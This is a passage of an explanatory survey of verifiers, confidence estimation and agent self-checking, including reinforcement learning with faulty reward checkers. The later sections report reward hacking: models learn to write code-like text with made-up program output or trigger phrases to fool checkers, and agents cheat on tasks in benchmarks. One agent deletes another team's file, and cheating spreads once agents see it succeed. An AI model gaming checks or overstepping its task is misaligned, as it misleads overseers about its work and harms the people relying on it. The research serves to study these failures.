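The probe had a modest lead in AUROC, but at 95% accuracy it automated almost three times as many answers as the next best score. AUROC reflects the whole ranking, while the number of answers that can be automated at a strict accuracy target depends on how few mistakes rank near the top. The three scores with the lowest calibration error automated almost no answers at 95%. Gemma's stated confidence took only 8 different values and its judge score only 13, which left few places to set a threshold.

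The probe's own poor calibration was easy to fix, since rescaling its scores afterwards cut the error from 0.22 to 0.006.

At the 95% setting, about 43% of the answers sent for human review were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so the gate made better use of reviewers' time than random selection would have. But it also accepted about 16% of the wrong answers. This share is the wrong acceptance rate that SSV controls, and it can be much higher than the 5% error rate among released answers.

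These thresholds have no formal guarantee. Alves and Vermeersch first chose them on the same answers they used to measure performance, then repeated the test using separate answers for choosing and measuring. The probe's coverage at 95% was 61.9%, almost unchanged. The linear text classifier reached 94.2% instead of its 97% target, so its error rate was nearly double the intended rate.

The drop was larger on new kinds of questions. On six other question-answering datasets, where Gemma was right 65% of the time, the probe could automate only 20.7% of answers at 95% accuracy, even with a threshold chosen on those same answers. No other score could automate more than 0.4%. The study covers one small model and mostly short answers copied from a passage, so the figures may not carry over to long reasoning. Egen AI, the consulting company that employs both researchers, funded the work.

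Other methods do guarantee a maximum error rate among released answers, but they need stronger assumptions than SSV. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes an LLM judge that searches the web when its confidence is low and passes the case to a person if its confidence stays low. The guarantee requires labelled examples drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases to be judged, so the guarantee could fail after a change like the one in Alves and Vermeersch's test.

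*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) allows the model and the questions to change during use, within limits. Its method uses agreement between five samples as the score and a rule-based verifier to determine which answers count as errors. The system releases no answers until the evidence shows that some score threshold is safe. The error bound then holds at all times simultaneously, with an allowance that shrinks as the system releases more answers. Meeting a strict target can take a long time, because halving the margin by which a threshold meets the target roughly quadruples the time needed to certify it.

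## Agents that act on unreliable tool and test feedback

An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or editing files, and reads the result of each before choosing the next. Each result stays in the text the model reads, so a false one can affect every later step.

Suppose an agent solving √(y − 1) = 4 asks a calculator for 4² and gets 18. It writes y − 1 = 18 and then y = 19. The second equation follows from the first, so redoing the addition would not reveal the error. To find it, the agent would have to recalculate 4² or substitute 19 into the original equation.

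Confidence in single steps is a poor guide to success on the whole task, because steps depend on each other. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 25% chance of success. But if one coin toss decides both steps, the task succeeds 50% of the time when both need heads, and never when one needs heads and the other tails. A confidence of 50% at each step is perfectly calibrated in every case. In a text game set in a simulated house, Lin and colleagues found that successful steps tended to occur together, so multiplying their success rates gave estimates that were too low after the first few steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

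### When a tool is worse than no tool

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent does worse with a faulty tool than with one that returns nothing. The agent had up to eight steps to search Wikipedia-style pages, look up text in them and give an answer. The prompt, available actions and model settings stayed the same while the search results varied. The agent received relevant text, text from the wrong pages, or no evidence. With no evidence, it had to rely on the model's existing knowledge.

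The table shows the main results. HotpotQA scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer and has a maximum of 100. Scores for GSM8K and for FEVER, where the task is to judge whether evidence supports a claim, are the percentage of correct answers. In the GSM8K test, the faulty calculator's results were off by about 10%.

| Task and model | Correct results | No results | Wrong results |
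|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| GSM8K with calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

Wrong results were worse than no results in every row. The figures also give a rough idea of how reliable a tool has to be, assuming it is either right or wrong throughout a question. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B would benefit from a tool that failed on fewer than 56% of questions. GPT-4o would benefit only if the tool failed on fewer than 21%, because it can answer many questions without evidence, and wrong results could make it miss those.

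The wrong results may not have misled the agents as often as the scores suggest. FEVER has at most three possible labels, so guessing should score far more than 3% or 11%. With wrong results on HotpotQA, GPT-4o averaged 7.81 of its eight steps, so it may often have run out of steps while still searching. Making the agent answer from memory on its last step might have recovered some of the loss.

The damage also depended on how long the fault lasted. When Qwen2.5-7B got only pages that were related to the question but lacked the answer, it scored 9.5, still well below its score with no results. When only the first search was misleading, it scored 39.1, close to the 44.8 it reached with correct results throughout.

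Simple repairs helped only a little. A warning that tool results might be unreliable raised F1 by 1.4 to 5.7 points. Another method ran each search twice and replaced the result with a "no results" message unless the two texts were similar. When 70% of results were wrong, this filter raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 5.9 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 4.8.

Zhang and colleagues blame the models' limited knowledge, since an agent that rejects bad evidence still needs another way to answer. In the Qwen tests, the filter helped mainly on questions that Qwen could answer without evidence. It accepted no wrong results but rejected most of the correct ones. At the 70% fault rate, it accepted 8% of results, close to the 9% of cases in which both searches would have been correct. A single search would have been correct 30% of the time, so the filter discarded roughly 70% of the correct results.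 A filter that rejected fewer correct results might have helped even a model with little knowledge of its own.

Qwen2.5-7B used more hedging words in the first step of runs that later failed, but it usually still followed the misleading results, so its hedging did not show that it was rejecting bad evidence.

### Required and optional checks

*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested whether agents notice a single wrong tool result. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 31 mathematics problems and secretly changed at most one tool result in each attempt. For example, a solver might return only one of an equation's two roots. With correct tools, both models solved nearly every problem.

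They compared four policies. In the first, the agent worked with no added check. In the second, the system always asked it to review its work before accepting the answer. The third offered an optional check by a new copy of the model that saw only the problem and the disputed result, and the fourth offered an optional check by a different mathematical method. The table gives accuracy when the agent received a wrong result. In the table, any recalculation or cross-check counts as a check, even if the agent did not use the offered verifier.

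| Policy | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 | Attempts with a check | Right when checked | Right when unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added check | 72.4% | 81.5% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Required review | 100% | 100% | 50 of 55 | 50 of 50 | 5 of 5 |
| Optional new reviewer | 79.3% | 80.0% | 37 of 54 | 37 of 37 | 6 of 17 |
| Optional second method | 79.3% | 84.6% | 41 of 55 | 39 of 41 | 6 of 14 |

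The optional verifiers worked well when agents used them, but agents used one in only 7 of 54 attempts and the other in only 19 of 55. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how often agents check than of which check is best. The agents also chose when to check, and may have done so mainly when the error was obvious. With only 25 to 29 attempts per model and policy, the improvement from required review was statistically significant for Haiku (p = 0.008) but not for Sonnet (p = 0.06).

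Perfect recovery is also unlikely to carry over to harder tasks. The problems were simple enough to solve without a tool, and the fault disappeared after one call. In 11 of the 55 attempts with required review, the agent repeated the same call and got the correct value. The faulty calculator in the GSM8K test above returned the same wrong value each time, so repeating the call would not have helped there.

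### Agents that test their own work

Coding agents can often get feedback by running the programs they write. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents solve by typing commands. Ten models each attempted every task three times, using the same basic agent program, which did not tell them to test their work.

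For each attempt, three language models marked when the agent first had a complete solution and classified the outcome of its next round of checks. Luo and colleagues then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a new environment and ran the official tests, so they could compare the agent's own checks with the solution's actual quality. The labels contain some errors, since each model matched human-reviewed labels only 77% to 87% of the time on a sample of 20 attempts.

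Agents checked a complete solution 99.5% of the time. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong in 92.65% of cases on average. But the checks detected only 61.4% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.4% of those. The table gives percentages for six of the models and the average for all ten.

| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Right if no error found | Final solution right |
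|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 69.8 | 23.7 | 29.8 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3 | 66.0 | 32.7 | 42.2 | 46.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6 | 48.9 | 67.9 | 55.8 | 77.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 71.2 | 67.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 75.5 | 64.2 | 78.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8 | 53.8 | 75.7 | 62.8 | 78.7 |
| Average of ten | 31.9 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 51.5 | 57.3 |

These checks rejected about 10% of correct solutions (ρ−) and passed nearly 39% of incorrect ones (ρ+). A pass therefore multiplied the odds that a solution was correct by only about 2.3, and 51.5% of the solutions that passed were correct.

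The reliability of error reports depends on how many first solutions are wrong, which was about two thirds here. If only 10% were wrong and the checks stayed the same, about 40% of error reports would be correct. An agent that trusted every report would then often try to repair a working solution.

Stronger models generally detected a smaller share of their own errors but repaired far more of those they found. They may make fewer obvious errors, which would fit the earlier finding that judges miss more of the mistakes that strong generators make.

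The detection figures cover only the first round of checks, so they understate how many errors the agents eventually fixed. Final solutions were correct 25 percentage points more often than first solutions. Fixing errors found in the first round accounts for roughly 18 or 19 of those points, so the agents must have fixed other errors later.

Luo and colleagues also trained smaller models to check their solutions better. The small model writes a complete solution, then a stronger teacher, GLM-5.2, tests and repairs it. The small model is trained only on the teacher's part of successful attempts. This raised the share of tasks solved from 26.6% to 36.3% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 46.4% to 63.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. Training on attempts written entirely by the teacher raised the shares only to 27.7% and 55.1%, probably because the teacher's solutions contain different mistakes from the ones the small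 model has to find.

### Confidence before, during and after a task

An estimate of an agent's chance of success would help a user decide whether to assign it a task, stop it early or accept its result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked for such estimates at different points in 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 27%.

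A separate copy of the same model made each estimate. It could read the project's code but not run it, so these results describe an agent reviewing work without testing it. Before the task, it saw only the project and the problem description, and afterwards it also saw the finished patch. In a second version of the final review, it was told to look for bugs before giving a probability.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after bug search | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after bug search |
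|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All the estimates were much too high and barely separated successes from failures. Estimates made before the task ranked outcomes slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished patch, which suggests that a plausible patch can be falsely reassuring. However, the differences are too small to be sure of this. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 0.50 to 0.75 before the task and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

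Looking for bugs sometimes gave the reviewer new information. One patch added a missing field to the list of data that a library website fetches. In an ordinary review, the reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. When looking for bugs, it noticed that a later function would drop the field again and gave 25%. The patch failed. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug search lowered estimates for good and bad patches by almost the same amount, which improves calibration without making the patches easier to tell apart. The bug search also cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review.

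Estimates made during the task were no better for deciding when to stop. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. The drop was slightly larger in runs that succeeded. GPT's estimates fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs. A rule that stopped an agent when its confidence fell would therefore have stopped many runs that went on to succeed.

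### Search tools and code tools

The type of tool may affect how confident an agent becomes. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without tools, only prompted to use tools, and trained to use them with reinforcement learning. The table shows the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions, so lower is better. Natural Questions consists of factual questions that people typed into a search engine.

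| Tool and test | No tool | Tool, prompting only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often crashes or returns an error message, which signals that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns text, often with words from the question, and the agent may mistake this for support for its answer. The act of searching may also make the agent more confident.

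This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The search tests used factual questions and the code tests used mathematics, so the results cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject. Confidence in mathematics was already about 0.97 without a tool, which left little room for it to rise. Even after falling, it was at least 0.868 on answers that were all wrong. A code tool gives this kind of warning only when it reports errors accurately, which the faulty calculator did not.

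To reduce overconfidence, Xuan and colleagues changed the reward used in reinforcement learning. If q is the agent's stated confidence, the reward is

- 1 + β₁ × [1 − (1 − q)²] for a right answer
- −β₂ × q² for a wrong answer

where β₁ and β₂ control how much confidence matters. A right answer always earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0. Under RLCR, the reward by Damani and colleagues described earlier, a right answer with zero confidence earns no more than a wrong one with zero confidence.

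If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, the average reward is still highest when q matches the answer's true chance p of being right. That maximum is p + βp², compared with p² under RLCR. Raising the chance of success on a very hard question from 0 to 10% therefore adds only 0.01 to the average reward under RLCR, but at least 0.1 under the new reward. RLCR gives an agent little reason to improve on hard questions when it can fail without penalty by stating zero confidence.

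The results fit this account. The agents trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the table shows their accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on a different set of factual questions, SimpleQA-verified.

| Model | Standard reward, accuracy | ECE | RLCR, accuracy | ECE | New reward, accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8% | 0.610 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 36.6% | 0.192 |
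| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% | 0.441 | 24.4% | 0.050 | 40.9% | 0.150 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2% | 0.287 | 33.1% | 0.036 | 41.8% | 0.106 |

RLCR gave the best calibration but greatly reduced accuracy, unlike in the earlier single-turn experiments. The new reward kept accuracy about the same and removed most of the calibration error. It helped less with the code tool on hard mathematics, where the 3-billion-parameter model's calibration error on AIME 2024 fell only from 0.692 to 0.573. All the models tested had 7 billion parameters or fewer.

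### Showing the agent confidence and evidence scores

An agent could also use confidence during a task to decide whether to keep searching. *CalVerT* (Vinod, Ding and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) describes a system that shows the agent two types of score before each action. The agent first breaks the question into smaller ones. For each one, it can accept its current answer, search for more evidence, rewrite the answer using the evidence it has, or divide the question further.

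The first type of score measures the model's confidence before it searches. It combines the model's judgement of whether its answer is correct with agreement between several sampled answers. The second type comes from a separate 7-billion-parameter verifier, which breaks the answer into claims and estimates how well the retrieved text supports each one. The agent sees both the average support and the support for the least-supported claim. The prompt explains the scores but sets no thresholds, whereas the rule in the previous section uses two.

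Vinod and colleagues tested the scores separately and together on 300 questions from each of two datasets. 2WikiMultihopQA questions need evidence from several pages, while WiTQA questions each ask for a single fact.

| Scores shown | 2WikiMultihopQA F1, Qwen3-32B | Turns | WiTQA F1, Mistral-24B | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 7.36 | 87.5 | 1.19 |
| Confidence only | 39.2 | 8.44 | 89.2 | 1.42 |
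| Evidence support only | 60.4 | 6.04 | 89.6 | 1.59 |
| Both | 69.7 | 5.49 | 89.2 | 1.49 |

On the harder questions, using both scores beat confidence alone by 30.5 points and evidence support alone by 9.3 points, but beat showing no scores by only 3.7 points. On WiTQA, using both did no better than using either score alone.

This experiment comes closer to directly testing the combination of the two signals than those in the earlier section on combining them, but its results depend on how the agent reacts to the scores as well as how much information they contain. With confidence alone, the agent kept dividing questions and rewriting answers until it ran out of turns. The confidence score was fixed before the search, so it stayed low even after the agent found good evidence. The evidence score changed with each new result, so the agent could use it to decide when to stop.

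Showing both scores raised F1 in six of the eight combinations of two models and four datasets, and lowered it in the other two. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero for only two of the gains, both with Qwen3-32B, and for one of the losses, a 2.7-point drop for Mistral-24B on HotpotQA. The agent often took fewer turns, but calculating the scores increased total computation by 159% to 247% in the four cases measured.

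Smaller models may need training to make use of the scores. Without training, Qwen3-8B did worse when given the scores. After reinforcement learning on 1,600 HotpotQA questions, it reached 45.6 with the scores and 39.7 without them, compared with 38.6 before training. The test used 200 separate questions.

### Gathering new evidence for disputed and agreed claims

For reports and spreadsheets, no single test can check the whole result. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, have the generator's own model check individual claims against the source files. The system starts with ten complete attempts at a task and then works in stages:

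1. One copy of the model finds claims on which the attempts differ and looks for evidence to settle them.
2. A second copy examines claims on which all the attempts agree and looks for evidence that they are wrong. It also looks for requirements that every attempt missed.
3. A third copy reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it where the evidence supports a change.

Suppose two attempts give a company's revenue as $100 million and a third gives $120 million. The first copy might find that the lower figure comes from a draft report and the higher one from the final version. The second copy might find that all three attempts mistook euros for dollars.

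Agreement among a model's attempts is a weak guide to which claims need checking. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,692 claims from Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at tasks in banking, consulting and law. All ten attempts agreed on 917 claims, but 34% of the agreed values were wrong. At least one attempt was right for 74% of the other 775 claims, while the most common value was right for only 47%. A system that checked only disagreements would therefore miss about 43% of the claims whose most common value was wrong.

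The next table gives average scores over five benchmarks of office and coding work. The ordinary verifier used the same model, files and tools as VeriHarness but lacked VeriHarness's staged procedure and its written library of common mistakes and ways to check for them.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote of 10 | 47.5 | 50.4 |
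| Ordinary verifier, choosing an attempt | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Ordinary verifier, choosing and revising | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and revising | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best of the 10 attempts, chosen with the official grader | 62.7 | 63.1 |

VeriHarness scored 6.2 and 6.4 points higher than a single attempt. Its lead of about 3 points over the ordinary verifier with revision better measures what the procedure and library add. With Claude Opus 4.8, the full system scored 56.1, compared with 54.3 when it investigated only disagreements and 52.6 when it investigated only agreed claims, so both parts contributed.

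The extra accuracy is expensive. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 to produce about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $40 for the ten attempts at each task. Checking them then adds computation and delay.

Errors shared by all ten attempts were still difficult to find. On the banking, consulting and law tasks, the second copy never rejected a correct claim that the attempts agreed on, but it missed many wrong ones. In about 70% of these misses, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result, but the error came in a later step. When the researchers had the model improve its own library using graded failures, the model added a warning that recalculating a value and getting the same result as the other attempts does not confirm that the value is right.

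## Training with faulty verifiers, and with confidence as the reward

When a system only selects or revises answers, a wrong verdict affects one task. In training, wrong verdicts change the model itself. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually compares each trace with others for the same problem:

1. The model writes a group of traces.
2. The verifier gives each trace a reward of 1 or 0.
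3. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the trace's advantage.
4. An update makes traces with a positive advantage more likely and traces with a negative one less likely.

The five traces in the first section ended in 17, 17, 17, 9 and 15. With a perfect checker, the three right traces each have an advantage of 0.82 and the two wrong ones each have −1.22. If the checker rejects one of the 17s because of a stray full stop, the other two 17s each get 1.22, and the rejected one gets −0.82, as do the wrong answers. If all five traces get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

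### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose the verifier's errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ− on average and a wrong one earns ρ+. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

If a share a of the traces is right, the mean reward is ρ+ + aJ. Subtracting it leaves, on average,

- right answers: (1 − ρ−) − (ρ+ + aJ) = (1 − a)J
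- wrong answers: ρ+ − (ρ+ + aJ) = −aJ

With a perfect verifier, these would be 1 − a and −a, so random errors multiply both by J. The table shows the results for a model that is right 30% of the time, using the error rates of the two MATH-500 checkers described earlier.

| Verifier | ρ+ | ρ− | J | Right answers, reward minus mean | Wrong answers, reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.70 | −0.30 |
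| Rule-based checker | 0 | 0.104 | 0.90 | +0.63 | −0.27 |
| LLM judge | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.50 | +0.35 | −0.15 |

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, changes these ratios slightly. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is then J/σ. In this example, the gap is 93% of the perfect verifier's with the rule-based checker and 46% with the judge.

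In their simplified model of training, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative, and nothing changes on average if it is zero. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the rewards while Qwen2.5-3B learned to write Python programs. Accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below.

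The theory also predicts that any positive J eventually leads to the same final accuracy, but real training runs stop before then. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy in these experiments reached 20.8% with correct rewards. With J at 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

The standard deviation may explain part of that difference. If a model is right 20% of the time, a ρ+ of 0.6 and a ρ− of 0.1 give a gap in advantage of 0.63. Swapping the two rates leaves J at 0.3 but widens the gap to 0.82, because fewer wrong answers earn a reward and the rewards vary less.

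False negatives matter more near the end of training, when most answers are right. In the theory, halving the remaining share of wrong answers means training about 1.4 times as long without false negatives, but twice as long with them.

#### Reversing 40% of the rewards

Models can learn from surprisingly bad rewards if the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right ones earned 0. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct. The updates pointed the right way on 60% of questions and the wrong way on 40%, so the net signal, J, was 20%. When half of the rewards were reversed, J was zero and the model did not learn.

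The result does not hold for every model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

How the errors are distributed within a group also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026), the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of a clean run when every reward in up to 15% of groups was reversed. Reversing only 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

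The advantage formula suggests a reason. If all eight traces in a group are right, their rewards are equal, so they normally have no effect on training. Reversing all eight rewards leaves them equal and changes nothing. But if the checker rejects only one, that trace gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get 0.38, so training makes a correct solution less likely. These errors average out over many groups, but they add noise to each update.

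### Errors the model can learn to trigger

A real verifier's errors often depend on the answer's format, wording or length. The model can learn to produce answers with the features that cause these errors, so ρ+ and ρ− change during training.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding known faults to a perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers. Each model trained for 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and four traces per problem. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 500 new problems.

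| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing a polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
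| Accepts anything containing a programming language's name | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors did fairly little harm, as did false negatives that the models could learn to avoid. When the checker rejected a common format, the models stopped using it. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector.

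Learnable false positives were much worse. With the 10% tolerance, ρ+ rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every trace then earned the same reward, so learning stalled. This is consistent with the theory, since J had fallen almost to zero.

The theory does not explain the collapse in the last row. That checker accepted every right answer, so ρ− was zero and J could not be negative. But the derivation of J assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass, and here the chance depended on how the model wrote the answer. The model, which could not run code, learned to write code-like text and make up the program's output. The checker rewarded these answers every time, though almost all of them were wrong.

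The polite opening word did less damage because it usually came before ordinary, mostly correct working. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a perfect verifier would have given the traces that contain a trigger. A negative value means these traces are worse than the rest of their group.

They then trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The four examples below show that both the conditional advantage and the phrase's initial frequency matter.

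| Conditional advantage | Share of traces with the phrase before training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

The two phrases with negative values had nearly the same conditional advantage, but only the more common one caused a collapse. The model learned to avoid the rarer phrase before benefiting from it.

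The checker's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how training will go. In another test, the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high but not slightly too low, or the reverse. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, yet training went worse than with the full range, probably because the rewards pushed the model's answers in one direction.

The trigger's reliability also matters. When the programming-language fault applied only 80% of the time, it delayed learning but did not cause a complete collapse. At 50%, the models did not exploit it. One likely reason is that using the trigger then yields less reward than trying to answer correctly, once the model is right more than half the time.

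The pattern held across three random seeds and for the larger OLMo3-32B. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, never wrote the programming-language name, so it did not collapse with that fault. It did collapse with most of the numerical tolerances, perhaps because it could already produce nearly correct answers.

These faults were artificial and limited to one simple task, but real judges can fail in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the same meaningless opening phrase because the judge accepted it. In another set of experiments, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

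Faulty test suites do not always have this effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on separate problems. Wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common over 800 steps.

### How often current models exploit checks

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a test published in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, gives some idea of how often finished models cheat. It reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives more results from the same test. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each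 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test covers faulty verifiers as well as agents that reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or cross a boundary they should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using.

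Cheating rates also depend heavily on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% of agents cheated, and 34% still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one.

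*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (ICML 2026), an earlier test of 13 models, reports reward-hacking rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. But Gupta and Joshi give its highest rate as 22.3%.

These figures show that many current models will exploit a weak check when they find one, though they don't measure how often this happens during training. Cheating learned in training may also spread to other behaviour. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

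### Asking a second model about rejected answers

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so one fix is to have a second model review only the rejections. Xu and colleagues built TinyV to do this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 159,000 rejected answers, half of them correct. If the rule accepts an answer, the trace gets its reward immediately. Otherwise, TinyV takes the problem, the reference answer and the model's answer as input, and can overturn the rejection.

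Early in training, the rule-based checker marked all eight traces wrong for about 50% of problems. When Xu and colleagues rechecked the answers with larger language models, the figure fell to 35%. So on about 15% of problems, the model had found at least one right answer but learned nothing from it. Many of these are probably hard problems, where right answers are rare and most worth learning from.

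The second model can also add false positives. If it corrects a share c of the wrongful rejections and accepts a share f of the wrong answers it sees, J changes by

c × ρ− − f × (1 − ρ+)

Suppose the rule has a ρ− of 0.14 and a ρ+ of zero, and the second model corrects 80% of wrongful rejections. J rises from 0.86 to 0.92 if the second model accepts 5% of wrong answers, but if it accepts 20%, J falls to 0.77 and the model being trained may learn to trigger the new false positives.

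The table shows accuracy in per cent after training with the rule alone and with TinyV added.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rule | Qwen2.5-7B, TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH-500 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Average | 51.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 60.0 |

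Most of the improvement comes from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to check. Without the benchmark, the average gain is 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Xu and colleagues also chose training problems on which the rule had made mistakes, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary training set. TinyV adds only about 6% overhead to training, but its false positive rate is unknown.

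Other repairs of this kind had similarly modest effects. Gupta and Joshi report that Huang and colleagues' combination of rules and a model added 2.3 points but lengthened training by 25.7%. Replacing Math-Verify with xVerify, a much more accurate checker, added only 0.8 points.

A process reward model (PRM) can also serve as the second model. In work that the survey covers, using a PRM's score as the main reward lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 71% to 31%. Using the PRM only when every trace in a group had failed avoided this drop.

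#### Correcting for known error rates

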